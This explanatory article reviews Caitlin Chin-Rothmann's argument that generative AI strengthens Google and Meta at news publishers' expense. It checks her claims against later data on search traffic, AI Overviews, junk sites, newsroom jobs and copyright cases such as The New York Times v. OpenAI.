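# Caitlin Chin-Rothmann on generative AI's risks to digital news

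## What did Caitlin Chin-Rothmann argue about AI and the news?

Caitlin Chin-Rothmann is a technology policy researcher who has written about how news publishers depend on the companies through which people find news online. Her main work on the subject is an August 2023 report on AI, particularly generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. She argued that AI would strengthen the companies that already controlled news outlets' access to readers and advertising income, chiefly Google and Facebook's owner, Meta. She thought governments would help journalism more by regulating how those companies behave than by forcing them to pay for news.

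Chin-Rothmann was a research analyst at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where she worked on privacy, AI, broadband and competition (Georgetown Public Policy Review, 2021). She later became a fellow in the Strategic Technologies Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, which now lists her as a former fellow. Until about 2023 she published as Caitlin Chin.

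Chin-Rothmann made most of her argument about news in a 2022 CSIS commentary and the 2023 report. She also discussed the subject on podcasts. In *Promoting a Healthy Digital Ecosystem for News*, she interviewed Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute. In 2024, she and James Lewis made *The Digital Dispatch*, a CSIS series with episodes on data brokers, deepfakes, and privacy and AI.

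### How online news earns its money

An online news site's two main sources of income are subscriptions, which readers usually buy to get past a paywall, and advertising. Publishers sell much of the ad space beside their articles through programmatic advertising, which automates the buying and selling. Every page view gives the publisher another slot to sell, so advertising income rises and falls with the number of visits.

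Many of those visits are referral traffic, meaning they come through a link on another service, such as a search engine or a social network. The analytics firm Parse.ly reported in *Facebook declines, Google grows as battle for news audiences continues* that Google and Facebook had each supplied about 35% of the external referrals it could identify for publishers over a two-year period. The online magazine Slate received more than 85 million clicks from outside sites and apps in January 2017, including 28 million from Facebook.

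A site that loses referrals loses advertising income almost immediately. Subscription income is less vulnerable because existing subscribers can go straight to the site, but new subscribers have to discover the publication first, and many people do that through search results and social feeds. A gatekeeper platform is a company that controls how publishers reach readers or advertisers. Google and Meta control both, and they also compete for advertising with the publishers they send readers to.

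### The 2022 commentary

Her CSIS commentary, *How to Balance the Scales between Newspapers and Technology Giants*, centers on that last point. The Pew Research Center estimates that advertising revenue at publicly traded US newspapers fell from $27.1 billion in 2011 to $9.6 billion in 2020. Over roughly the same decade, Google's annual advertising revenue grew from about $36.4 billion to $209.5 billion, and Meta's from $3.2 billion to $114.9 billion.

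This is because, she argues, both companies hold far more personal data than any newspaper, which lets them target advertisements at individuals much more precisely. When a platform shows a news headline and summary, users can read and discuss the story without opening the publisher's page, and the platform gathers more data about them from their activity. She says another cause, which no platform decided on, is that readers moved online and came to prefer aggregators.

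The figures aren't directly comparable, because the newspaper numbers cover only the United States and the platform numbers cover the world. The newspapers lost $17.5 billion a year, while Google and Meta together gained about $285 billion. Even if every dollar the newspapers lost had gone to the two companies, it would explain only about 6% of their growth. The rest must have come from elsewhere, including advertisers who never bought space in a newspaper. Her claim that the platforms have an advantage in selling advertisements is still consistent with these figures, but newspapers' losses can't be the main source of the platforms' growth.

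Her commentary opposed news bargaining laws, which push platforms to negotiate payments to publishers. She argued that these laws leave the data advantage intact and tie newsrooms more closely to the companies that hold it. She wanted Congress to pass a general privacy law and stronger competition rules instead.

### The 2023 report

ChatGPT appeared a few months after the commentary. It runs on a large language model, a generative AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Such a model can summarise a document or draft an article in seconds, but because it works from patterns of words, it can also produce fluent text that is false. When connected to a search engine, it can use web pages to write an AI search answer, a reply that may save the user from opening those pages.

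In *Navigating the Risks of Artificial Intelligence on the Digital News Landscape*, published by CSIS, Chin-Rothmann fitted this technology into the argument she had already made. She rejected the common advice that newsrooms must simply adapt, since outlets that had adapted to the platforms had suffered for it. "The sustainability of news cannot fall on publishers alone," she wrote. She set out four risks:

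1. Search engines may use AI to answer questions themselves and so send far fewer readers to news sites.
2. Social media platforms already use AI to rank posts, which allows them to push legitimate news below fake, spammy or manipulative material.
3. News executives may use chatbots to cut costs or justify layoffs, although chatbots cannot do a journalist's work.
4. Generative AI makes junk content cheap, which buries real news and draws money to made-for-advertising sites, websites of cheap content that exist to collect page views and advertising money.

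Her six recommendations range well beyond AI:

1. Governments should set competition rules in advance for dominant platforms, because lawsuits come too late to undo their market power.
2. Platforms and newsrooms alike should work under formal standards of ethics, fairness and transparency when they build or use AI.
3. Technology companies should respect the intellectual property of news outlets and other creators, especially when they train models on it.
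4. Privacy law should restrict behavioural advertising, which companies choose from data about the user, so that more money flows to contextual advertising, which they choose from the content of the page.
5. Large platforms should moderate content well enough for reliable news to remain visible.
6. Governments should support journalism as a public good, for example through tax credits or public funding.

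Unlike the other three risks, the risk from social media ranking doesn't depend on generative AI. It comes from the recommendation systems that decide what each user sees, which platforms were using years before ChatGPT. Newspapers once chose what a mass audience read. Chin-Rothmann argues that ranking algorithms took over that role on social media, where platforms tune them to maximise time on the screen. Platforms also carry less legal risk. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US statute, shields them from liability for most of what their users post, while a newspaper can be sued for a defamatory story. She uses this history as a precedent for what AI might do next.

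### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the personalised stream of posts users see when they open the site, would favour posts from friends and family over public content, including posts from publishers. In *Facebook Friends?* (2018), a study of the effects for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, Gruen and Townes quote the company's warning that pages might see their "reach, video watch time and referral traffic decrease". According to Digiday, a trade publication, Facebook expected news to shrink from 5% of the feed to 4%, which would imply that publishers would lose about a fifth of their share.

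Facebook presented the change as good for users' well-being, but Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported another motive in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, which draws on leaked internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The new system scored posts by the reactions they provoked: one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a significant comment or reshare.

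Chin-Rothmann writes that within six months BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% and ABC News's by 12%. BuzzFeed had built its business on articles that spread through social media, and she says early movers like it "were hit the hardest". In April 2023 BuzzFeed closed its Pulitzer-winning news division, citing revenue shortfalls. The New York Times, which had subscribers, was less exposed.

Hagey and Horwitz reported the percentages, which come from the measurement firm Comscore and compare each site's traffic from all sources in the first half of 2018 with the six months before. They don't separate the effect of the ranking change from that of anything else that happened in those months. ABC News, an old broadcaster, lost almost the same share of its traffic as BuzzFeed. The conservative site Breitbart and the local forum site Topix lost more, at 46% and 53%.

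Facebook traffic was also falling before the announcement. Ingram (2016), in *Facebook Traffic to U.S. News Sites Has Fallen by Double Digits*, reported steep declines at some leading publishers a year and a half earlier, and Slate's referrals had been falling since January 2017. Digiday cited one tracking tool that showed Facebook traffic to news publishers down 14% soon after the change, following a sharper drop in the months before.

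The damage was also uneven. Gruen and Townes compared eight nonprofit news organisations over the three months before and after the change. Five lost visitors from Facebook, three of those by about 30%, and the other three gained. Seven had more visitors overall. The sample is tiny, and one of the outlets that gained had benefited from a big story in its field, but the results suggest that outlets with other ways to reach readers could absorb the loss. By contrast, the women's site LittleThings shut down in February 2018 after its unpaid Facebook traffic fell by 75%, and its chief executive blamed the new ranking.

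So the precedent holds in general. Facebook made the 2018 change for its own reasons and predicted that publishers would lose readers, and many did. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the change was the final straw after years of shifting policies. Its link to the end of BuzzFeed News is much weaker. The two events were five years apart, and Press Gazette lists the 2018 change as one of several, between a 2014 move against clickbait and Facebook's 2022 decision to drop its fast-loading article format. Chin-Rothmann herself mentions another cause, pressure from BuzzFeed's investors for constant growth. Her contrast with the New York Times shows the danger of relying on one platform, but it also shows that a publisher's own choices made a difference.

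She also argues that the change hurt the standing of news on Facebook. She cites a leaked memo in which company data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news", and says the algorithm often ranked users' misinformation above publishers' trustworthy reporting. Her claim about ranking goes further than the memo passages Hagey and Horwitz quote, which don't directly compare misinformation with news. Facebook's researchers did find misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and the new formula gave reshares heavy weight, so it is reasonable to infer that false posts gained ground on news.

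Chin-Rothmann leaves out that publishers adapted to Facebook's ranking system. The company's researchers found publishers and political parties turning towards outrage because it drew comments. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". This arguably strengthens her case, since a ranking system does more harm by changing what newsrooms write than by merely hiding it. Facebook's integrity staff proposed remedies, and in spring 2020 the company reduced the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, though only for civic and health information and in a few countries. Mark Zuckerberg declined to extend the change if it would reduce engagement.

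### Did Americans stop getting news on Facebook?

Chin-Rothmann also supports the precedent by writing that only 31% of US adults reported consuming news on Facebook by 2022, compared with 66% in 2016. She credits both figures to the Pew Research Center. The two percentages describe different groups of people, so they do not show that Facebook's news audience halved, although readers will take them that way.

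The 66% is a share of Facebook users, while the 31%, from Pew Research Center's *Wave 112 Social Media and Platform Survey Final Topline* (2022), is a share of all adults. *News Use Across Social Media Platforms 2016* (Gottfried and Shearer, 2016), the source of the 66%, also gives the figure for all US adults, which was 44%. Among all adults, then, the fall is 13 percentage points instead of 35.

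Even 13 points is probably too many, because Pew changed its question. Up to 2019 it asked people whether they "ever" got news on a site, and from 2020 whether they did so "regularly", to which fewer people will say yes. Pew's *News Use Across Social Media Platforms in 2020* warns against direct comparison with earlier years. A note in its *American Trends Panel Wave 51 July 2019 Topline* (2019) also reports a smaller break in comparability before 2019.

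Comparisons within each series are safer. For the months around the ranking change, Axios' *More users getting news on Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube* (2017) gives the adult figure for 2017, and *News Use Across Social Media Platforms 2018* (Shearer and Matsa, 2018) gives the figures for the following summer. *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) covers the later series up to August 2026.

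| Year | Pew's question | Facebook users who get news there | US adults who get news there | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Older wording | 66% | 44% | Gottfried and Shearer |
| 2017 | Older wording | 68% | 45% | Shearer and Matsa; Axios |
| 2018 | Older wording | 67% | 43% | Shearer and Matsa |
| 2020 | "Regularly" | 54% | 36% | Atske |
| 2022 | "Regularly" | 44% | 31% | Atske |
| 2023 | "Regularly" | 43% | 30% | Atske |
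| 2026 | "Regularly" | 57% | 40% | Atske |

The figures barely changed between 2017, before the change, and 2018, after it. The share of adults fell from 36% in 2020 to 31% in 2022, but by 2026 it was higher than in 2020. Writing in 2023, Chin-Rothmann could not have known about the recovery, but Pew's own reports already showed the mismatch between users and adults.

However, people can get news on Facebook without visiting a news site. Someone who reads a headline in the feed and scrolls on may count as a news consumer in Pew's survey, but the publisher earns nothing. In 2018, many publishers lost visits from Facebook while the share of Americans who got news there stayed level. That pattern fits her larger argument better than the collapse she reported, because it suggests that a platform can keep its news audience while sending fewer readers to publishers. She adds that Facebook's retreat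 made many publishers rely more on Google. The nonprofit data offer modest support for this, since visitors from search engines rose at seven of the eight outlets in the months after the change.

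## How does she expect AI to harm news outlets, and has it done so?

Chin-Rothmann first predicts that if Google uses generative AI to answer questions itself, news publishers will lose some page views and the income that depends on them. In her CSIS report, she writes that Google handles about 92% of the world's searches and sends news websites about 24 billion views a month, which may be more than a third of their traffic.

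How much traffic a site loses when search visits fall depends heavily on the share of its visits that come from search. If a site has 900,000 visits a month and a third come from search, a 30% fall in search visits removes 90,000 visits, or 10% of its total. A third is probably too high for a typical news site. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* gives a figure of 19% for 565 US and UK publishers in July 2025, from the analytics firm Chartbeat, and even that includes Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles on phones. At 19%, the same fall would reduce the site's total traffic by about 6%.

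### Do AI search answers stop people clicking?

In May 2024 Google added AI Overviews, its AI search answers, to ordinary US search results, usually above the links. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview only 1% of the time.

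The gap remained after the researchers accounted for each query's wording and each user's habits. But they can't rule out that Google shows overviews mostly for questions that a sentence or two can answer, for which people might not have clicked on a result anyway.

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment with 1,065 US Chrome users, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, users who could see it made 0.38 clicks per search on ordinary results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by users for whom it was hidden. On searches that didn't trigger one, the two groups behaved alike.

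In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8%. They found no change in clicks on sponsored links, so Google kept its advertising clicks while other websites lost visitors. The overviews didn't make users more satisfied with their searches, and people who clicked through didn't spend more time on the sites they reached. This is strong evidence for Chin-Rothmann's mechanism, although the participants were all desktop users and the experiment covered websites in general, not news sites specifically.

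A study of Wikipedia found a much smaller effect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions. Readers of those versions mostly lived where Google had not yet made AI overviews a default. After May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French.

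The two results are compatible because the experiment measured what happens when an overview appears, while the Wikipedia study averaged over all search visits, including many without one. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss fell on American readers, it would be closer to 13% of their search visits.

Neither study separates news from other content. Google disables AI Overviews for some news queries, particularly about breaking stories, but shows them for background questions, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). News sites also publish recipes, television listings and travel guides, which are more exposed to AI Overviews.

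### How much traffic have publishers lost?

Chartbeat, whose software counts readers for thousands of websites, provides the broadest measurements. Its figures appear in the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), Tobitt's *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (2026), Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), and Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026).

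| Period | Change in Google search traffic to publishers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to late 2025 | −21% | Tobitt |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% | Reuters Institute |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% | Axios |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% | Abu-Fadel |

Search traffic fell more over one year than over two and a half years, so it must have risen before it dropped. If the figures cover the same sites, it was about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. The US presidential election was that November, so part of the 33% fall is probably a return to normal after a busy month for news. The Reuters Institute says it isn't clear how much of the decline comes from AI Overviews.

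The election can't explain the 40% fall, which starts from July 2025 and was twice as steep as the previous year's. But AI Overviews probably don't explain all of it. They appeared on about 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If those searches had supplied 42% of a site's search visits, a 38% cut in those visits would reduce the site's search traffic by about 16%. Google's changes to its ranking, competition from chatbots and falling interest in news could all account for some of the rest.

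*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that both direct and search visits to news publishers fell after May 2024. The drop in direct visits is evidence of a wider decline, because AI Overviews don't appear when a reader types in a site's address. More recent data fit Chin-Rothmann's account better. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reports that direct traffic grew while search traffic shrank.

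Total readership has fallen much less than search traffic. According to Search Engine Land, publishers' weekly page views fell 6% from 2024 to 2025, close to the worked example's prediction for a 19% search share. Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, reports that search supplied 12% of those publishers' page views by autumn 2026. That is far below the one-third share in Chin-Rothmann's report, though the share can also fall because other traffic grows.

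*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports a larger loss for the biggest US sites, with visits falling 30% between November 2024 and August 2026, although this comparison also starts in the election month. Small publishers have lost the most search traffic, which is consistent with Chin-Rothmann's concern for smaller outlets.

Publishers' own claims vary far more than these measurements:

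- DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. That is a worst case, and the company was making a complaint.
- Ziff Davis, a large digital publisher, reported a fall of about 37% in Google referrals, according to Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*. This is close to Chartbeat's average.
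- *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a trade survey with a median decline of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025. It also describes a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after losing 90% of its traffic.
- Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. The period starts two years before AI Overviews, so they can't be responsible for the whole loss.

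The most quoted number is a forecast from a Reuters Institute survey, in which media leaders expected search traffic to fall by 43% over three years. About a fifth of them expected to lose more than 75%.

Chatbots have not made up the difference. ChatGPT's referrals more than tripled in 2025, but chatbots still supplied under 1% of publishers' page views, Axios reports. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, 10% of people used chatbots for news each week in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called them their main source. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the same research found that 42% of these users say they always or often click through to the original source, though they may overstate how often they do.

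### Paywalls and people who cannot pay

Chin-Rothmann expects publishers that lose search traffic to rely more on paywalls. She notes that 76% of US newspapers had one in 2019, up from 60% in 2017, and argues that there aren't enough paying readers to support every publication. People who can't afford subscriptions would then depend on whatever they find free on social media and search engines. She cites the journalism professor Stephen Bates, who warns of news deserts created by income instead of geography.

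The first part of this argument looks sound. Subscriptions and memberships are the most common revenue priority among the commercial publishers in the Reuters Institute's survey, ahead of advertising. But only 17% of people internationally and 10% in the United Kingdom pay, according to the latest Digital News Report figures cited by the journalism blog One Man and His Blog (2026). Paywalls were also spreading years before ChatGPT, so AI has at most strengthened an existing trend.

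There is much less evidence that people who can't pay are becoming worse informed because of AI. A free AI search answer might give them facts they would otherwise have missed, but they can't easily tell when the answer is wrong. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links and citations made people trust AI search answers more, even when the citations were incorrect or invented.

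She also argues that chatbots can't offer diverse perspectives the way journalists can, so people will stay in their ideological bubbles. A trial at the Washington Post suggests the opposite. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's search box in late 2024. Above the usual results, the Post showed some of them an AI answer that cited up to five of its articles. The AI answers spread readers' collective attention more widely and gave them more information in common. But every article came from one professionally edited newspaper, so the result may not hold for a chatbot that draws on the whole web.

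### Junk sites and advertising money

Her next prediction is about news outlets' income more than their readers. Programmatic advertising lets a company buy ads aimed at a certain kind of person without choosing which websites carry them. Owners of made-for-advertising sites exploit this by filling articles with phrases people search for, then selling several ad slots each time someone opens a page.

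A large language model makes it much cheaper to run a junk site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that an ordinary publisher earns about $9 to $31 in advertising per thousand page views. At $9, an article that costs $50 to write needs more than 5,500 views to cover its cost, while one that costs ten cents needs about 11. A junk site may earn less per view, but it can still profit from articles that get very few views.

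By August 2023, NewsGuard, a company that tracks unreliable websites, had found 437 sites that used generative AI to publish large numbers of fictitious articles. Some headlines included a chatbot's apology for lacking up-to-date information. The sites carried ads from major brands, including Subaru and Citigroup, and Google's advertising exchange had placed almost all of the ads.

Chin-Rothmann also cites the Association of National Advertisers, which estimated in June 2023 that made-for-advertising sites took about $13 billion of the $88 billion spent each year through automated exchanges. She says this money could be a lifeline for news outlets if not for the spread of AI-generated content. That claim goes too far because the estimate covers all made-for-advertising sites. Most of them can't have been among NewsGuard's 437, which would have needed to earn about $30 million each to account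 for the total. Advertisers who left junk sites could also spend their money anywhere, including on Google and Meta.

AI-written sites have multiplied since then. The Reuters Institute cites the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who has identified more than 4,000 fake news sites that use generative AI, and NewsGuard, which found that "zombie" local news sites now outnumber real ones in the United States. Neither uses the same definition as the earlier count of 437, so comparing the figures doesn't give a growth rate. The figures also don't show how much advertising money the sites receive.

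### Fake newsrooms and deepfakes

Generative AI can also imitate journalists. Chin-Rothmann gives the example of Wolf News, a nonexistent broadcaster whose AI-generated videos supporting the Chinese Communist Party appeared on Facebook in 2022. A newer case is North London News, a website that rewrites other outlets' stories, introduces errors and uses American spellings. In 2018, far-right groups spread deepfake pornography of the journalist Rana Ayyub in retaliation for her reporting, and she then faced years of harassment and death threats.

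The reach of such material depends on its type. A few days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video circulated in which the eventual winner, Catherine Connolly, appeared to withdraw. The Reuters Institute says most election fakes gain little traction, though some occasionally take off. AI-made entertainment does much better, with one TikTok video of rabbits on a trampoline drawing 25 million views. News outlets therefore face more competition for attention, but there is little evidence that fake newsrooms have taken a large share of their readers. Reach also isn't the only measure of harm, since the people who attacked Ayyub didn't need a mass audience to make her work dangerous.

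### Are newsrooms replacing journalists?

Chin-Rothmann supports her warning about layoffs with two failed experiments from 2023. The technology site CNET published AI-generated articles for months without clear disclosure, then paused in January after readers and others found errors and plagiarised wording. In July, G/O Media, which owned Gizmodo, published AI-generated entertainment articles full of mistakes without first consulting its editorial staff.

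These cases show that managers were willing to publish poor AI-written work. The two labour studies she adds don't show that generative AI displaces journalists. In one, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere estimated that large language models could affect the jobs of 80% of US workers, with journalists among the most exposed. But AI can affect a reporter's job without replacing the reporter, for example by transcribing interviews. The other study found that companies that adopted more AI hired fewer people between 2010 and 2018. That period ended four years before ChatGPT appeared, and the correlation doesn't show that AI caused the reduction in hiring.

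So far, few news executives report large job cuts because of AI. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 280 media leaders from 51 countries, 67% said AI had not reduced their staff, 16% said it had reduced it slightly, and 9% said it had added roles or costs. Executives have reasons to play down job losses, so this is weak evidence against her prediction. AI may also threaten more jobs by drawing readers away than by writing articles, because publishers that lose search traffic have less money for salaries.

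Some outlets have built AI into their production instead. Newsquest, a British regional publisher, has more than 30 "AI-assisted reporters" who use a tool to draft up to 30 stories a day and then check the drafts. Velora Cycling, a specialist news site, has one human editor and does work that would once have needed a large team. Journalists at these outlets may not have lost jobs, but AI can still reduce employment if publishers don't create jobs they otherwise would have.

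Accuracy remains a problem. The European Broadcasting Union found that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini misrepresented news content almost half the time. The Washington Post launched an AI-generated podcast service even though its own tests had found misattributed quotes and misinterpreted facts. The Post's decision closely resembles what Chin-Rothmann criticised at CNET.

Several of her statements about the technology are out of date. She wrote that ChatGPT had no internet connection and didn't cite sources by default, but it now gives current news with links. She also said that models were suited to tasks such as summarising and lacked skills such as original analytical thinking. They can now do long analyses and complete whole software projects. The New York Times used AI to examine thousands of podcasts and videos about the activist Charlie Kirk's movement in two weeks, when similar investigations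 had taken a year or more. Her point about building relationships with sources holds up better, because sources must still decide whom to trust with what they know.

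## Should AI companies and platforms pay for the news they use?

People who say technology companies should pay for news may want AI companies to pay for training models on articles or for letting chatbots draw on articles when answering. Or they may want platforms to pay for the headlines, excerpts and links they display. In her CSIS report, Chin-Rothmann supports recognising publishers' rights over training but opposes compulsory payment for links. AI search answers have since blurred the distinction because they use an article's text and also link to it.

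### How articles become training data

A developer first downloads web pages with its own automated program, called a crawler, or gets them from an existing archive. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says the company used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's index of billions of pages, and also built its own datasets. Both included news articles. Scripts then extract the readable text from each page's code, sometimes leaving out the byline or copyright notice. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The finished model can sometimes reproduce passages from the articles, though it isn't a searchable library of them.

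Publishers say OpenAI also obtained more than 1.8 million New York Times articles under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Common Crawl's archive contains some paywalled articles because its crawler never runs the code that checks for a subscription.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

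The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and several other publishers have brought similar claims. OpenAI's defence is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

OpenAI calls its use of news articles transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. Journalists wrote the articles for people to read, while OpenAI used them to extract facts and patterns of language. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so OpenAI argues that a chatbot may report those facts in its own words.

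Chin-Rothmann wrote that verbatim output might contradict the argument that AI companies' use of news is transformative. The evidence on this point favours OpenAI. Its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles they tested, despite using more than 250 million prompts and special model settings. However, the publishers accuse OpenAI of hiding datasets and chat logs, and in July 2026 they asked the judge to penalise it (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI denies the accusation.

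The publishers' better argument is commercial substitution, since a chatbot can replace a visit to a news site without copying a sentence from it. They cite Microsoft's internal records, which show that people clicked through to their sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search. They also argue that cheap machine-written articles dilute the market for human-written ones. By their calculation, a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 to generate, or less than a cent each.

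OpenAI replies that copyright doesn't protect publishers from losing readers to a summary of the facts. Its economist found that people who adopted ChatGPT didn't visit the plaintiffs' sites less. The Times's revenue has grown since the chatbot appeared, but it might have grown faster without ChatGPT. The publishers say OpenAI must prove there was no harm, because fair use is a defence. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, accuses the technology industry of seeking a "radical revision of fair use doctrine".

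The United States (2026) filed in support of OpenAI, warning that misreading fair use would hold back scientific progress. The Justice Department argued that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

The case now covers 10.8 million articles. On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, and any trial would probably begin in 2027.

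The judge may treat training differently from the tool that lets ChatGPT fetch current web pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, urged him to do so in a brief supporting neither side. It argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. If the court agrees, publishers would have a stronger claim over AI search answers than over training, which Chin-Rothmann emphasized.

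### What other US courts have decided

Two California judges ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge found that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors who sued presented too little evidence of harm. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor, that judge's view is that training is usually not fair use. The judge also suggested that news might be especially vulnerable to competition from AI-generated text, and the publishers now quote him against OpenAI.

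The only appeal court to rule so far found against an AI developer. Ross Intelligence had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing search engine. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that this was not fair use because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose.

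Lawyers disagree about how far that ruling reaches. Ross's system only returned passages from court opinions and wrote nothing new. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for a group of copyright owners, Madigan argues that the court's reasoning threatens generative AI too. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance criticises the court's treatment of fair use. The decision doesn't bind the New York court, but its emphasis on competition helps publishers more than the California rulings do.

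### Would payment be enough?

Chin-Rothmann doubts that payment would do much for journalism, even if publishers win the right to it. Models need so much text that most creators' shares would be tiny, and famous outlets can negotiate better terms than small ones. The damage to writers' livelihoods may also outlast any licence and become permanent. A lasting royalty would be very hard to calculate, because nobody can easily trace a model's later output to particular articles.

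When Chin-Rothmann published her report, the Associated Press had just become the first news organisation to announce a licensing deal with OpenAI. The AP gave OpenAI access to archived articles going back to 1985 in return for fees and the use of OpenAI's software. By the end of 2024, more than 20 publications had signed up, including The Atlantic and titles owned by News Corp, Hearst and Condé Nast, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

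These licences support her point about bargaining power. The Wall Street Journal reported that News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year. OpenAI has mostly given local outlets other support, such as grants and training through nonprofit partners. Local outlets also can't easily threaten to sue, given that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its AI cases. Even for the Times, Amazon's payments would cover little more than 1% of the nearly $2 billion the company spends on its journalism each year.

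Anthropic's settlement with book authors shows how a large sum shrinks when many people share it. In 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, before legal fees. If the same amount were divided among the 10.8 million articles in the Times case, it would come to about $139 per article. A local paper with 20,000 of those articles would receive almost $2.8 million, which would matter a great deal to a small newsroom. But the 10.8 million articles come from only five groups of publishers. If the money were divided among a billion articles, the same paper would receive a one-time payment of $30,000.

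However, the settlement is a poor guide to what publishers might get when a developer trains on articles it obtained legally. Anthropic paid over pirated copies of books, after the judge had found the training itself lawful. How OpenAI obtained paywalled articles could matter more. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that newly unsealed evidence in the Times case could strengthen publishers in licensing talks.

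Chin-Rothmann also thought successful lawsuits could drastically slow or even pause sales of language models, but that hasn't happened. Anthropic's settlement, the largest so far, was about 0.16% of the company's $965 billion valuation in July 2026.

Her argument about royalties still holds for training, but it is weaker for chatbots that search the web, because they retrieve particular pages that their operators can count. In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity set aside $42.5 million to share with publishers according to how its products used their work. Such payments could continue as long as people keep asking chatbots about the news, although the operator still counts the uses and sets the rate.

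### Collective and statutory licences

Publishers could get better terms by bargaining together. Danish publishers already negotiate through a single organisation. In the United States, the RSL Collective, launched in 2025, offers AI companies a joint licence modelled on music licences. But US antitrust law limits how far competing newspapers can cooperate, and a collective can't sell AI companies a licence if the courts rule that they don't need one.

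A statutory licence would go further by letting anyone use a work without asking, provided they pay a rate set by a public body. The United States has used one for recorded songs since 1909, and an Indian government committee proposed one for AI training in December 2025. Such a licence would answer two of Chin-Rothmann's objections, because small outlets would get the same rate as large ones and payment wouldn't end when a contract expired. But publishers would lose the right to refuse, and someone would still have to decide how much an article had contributed to a model.

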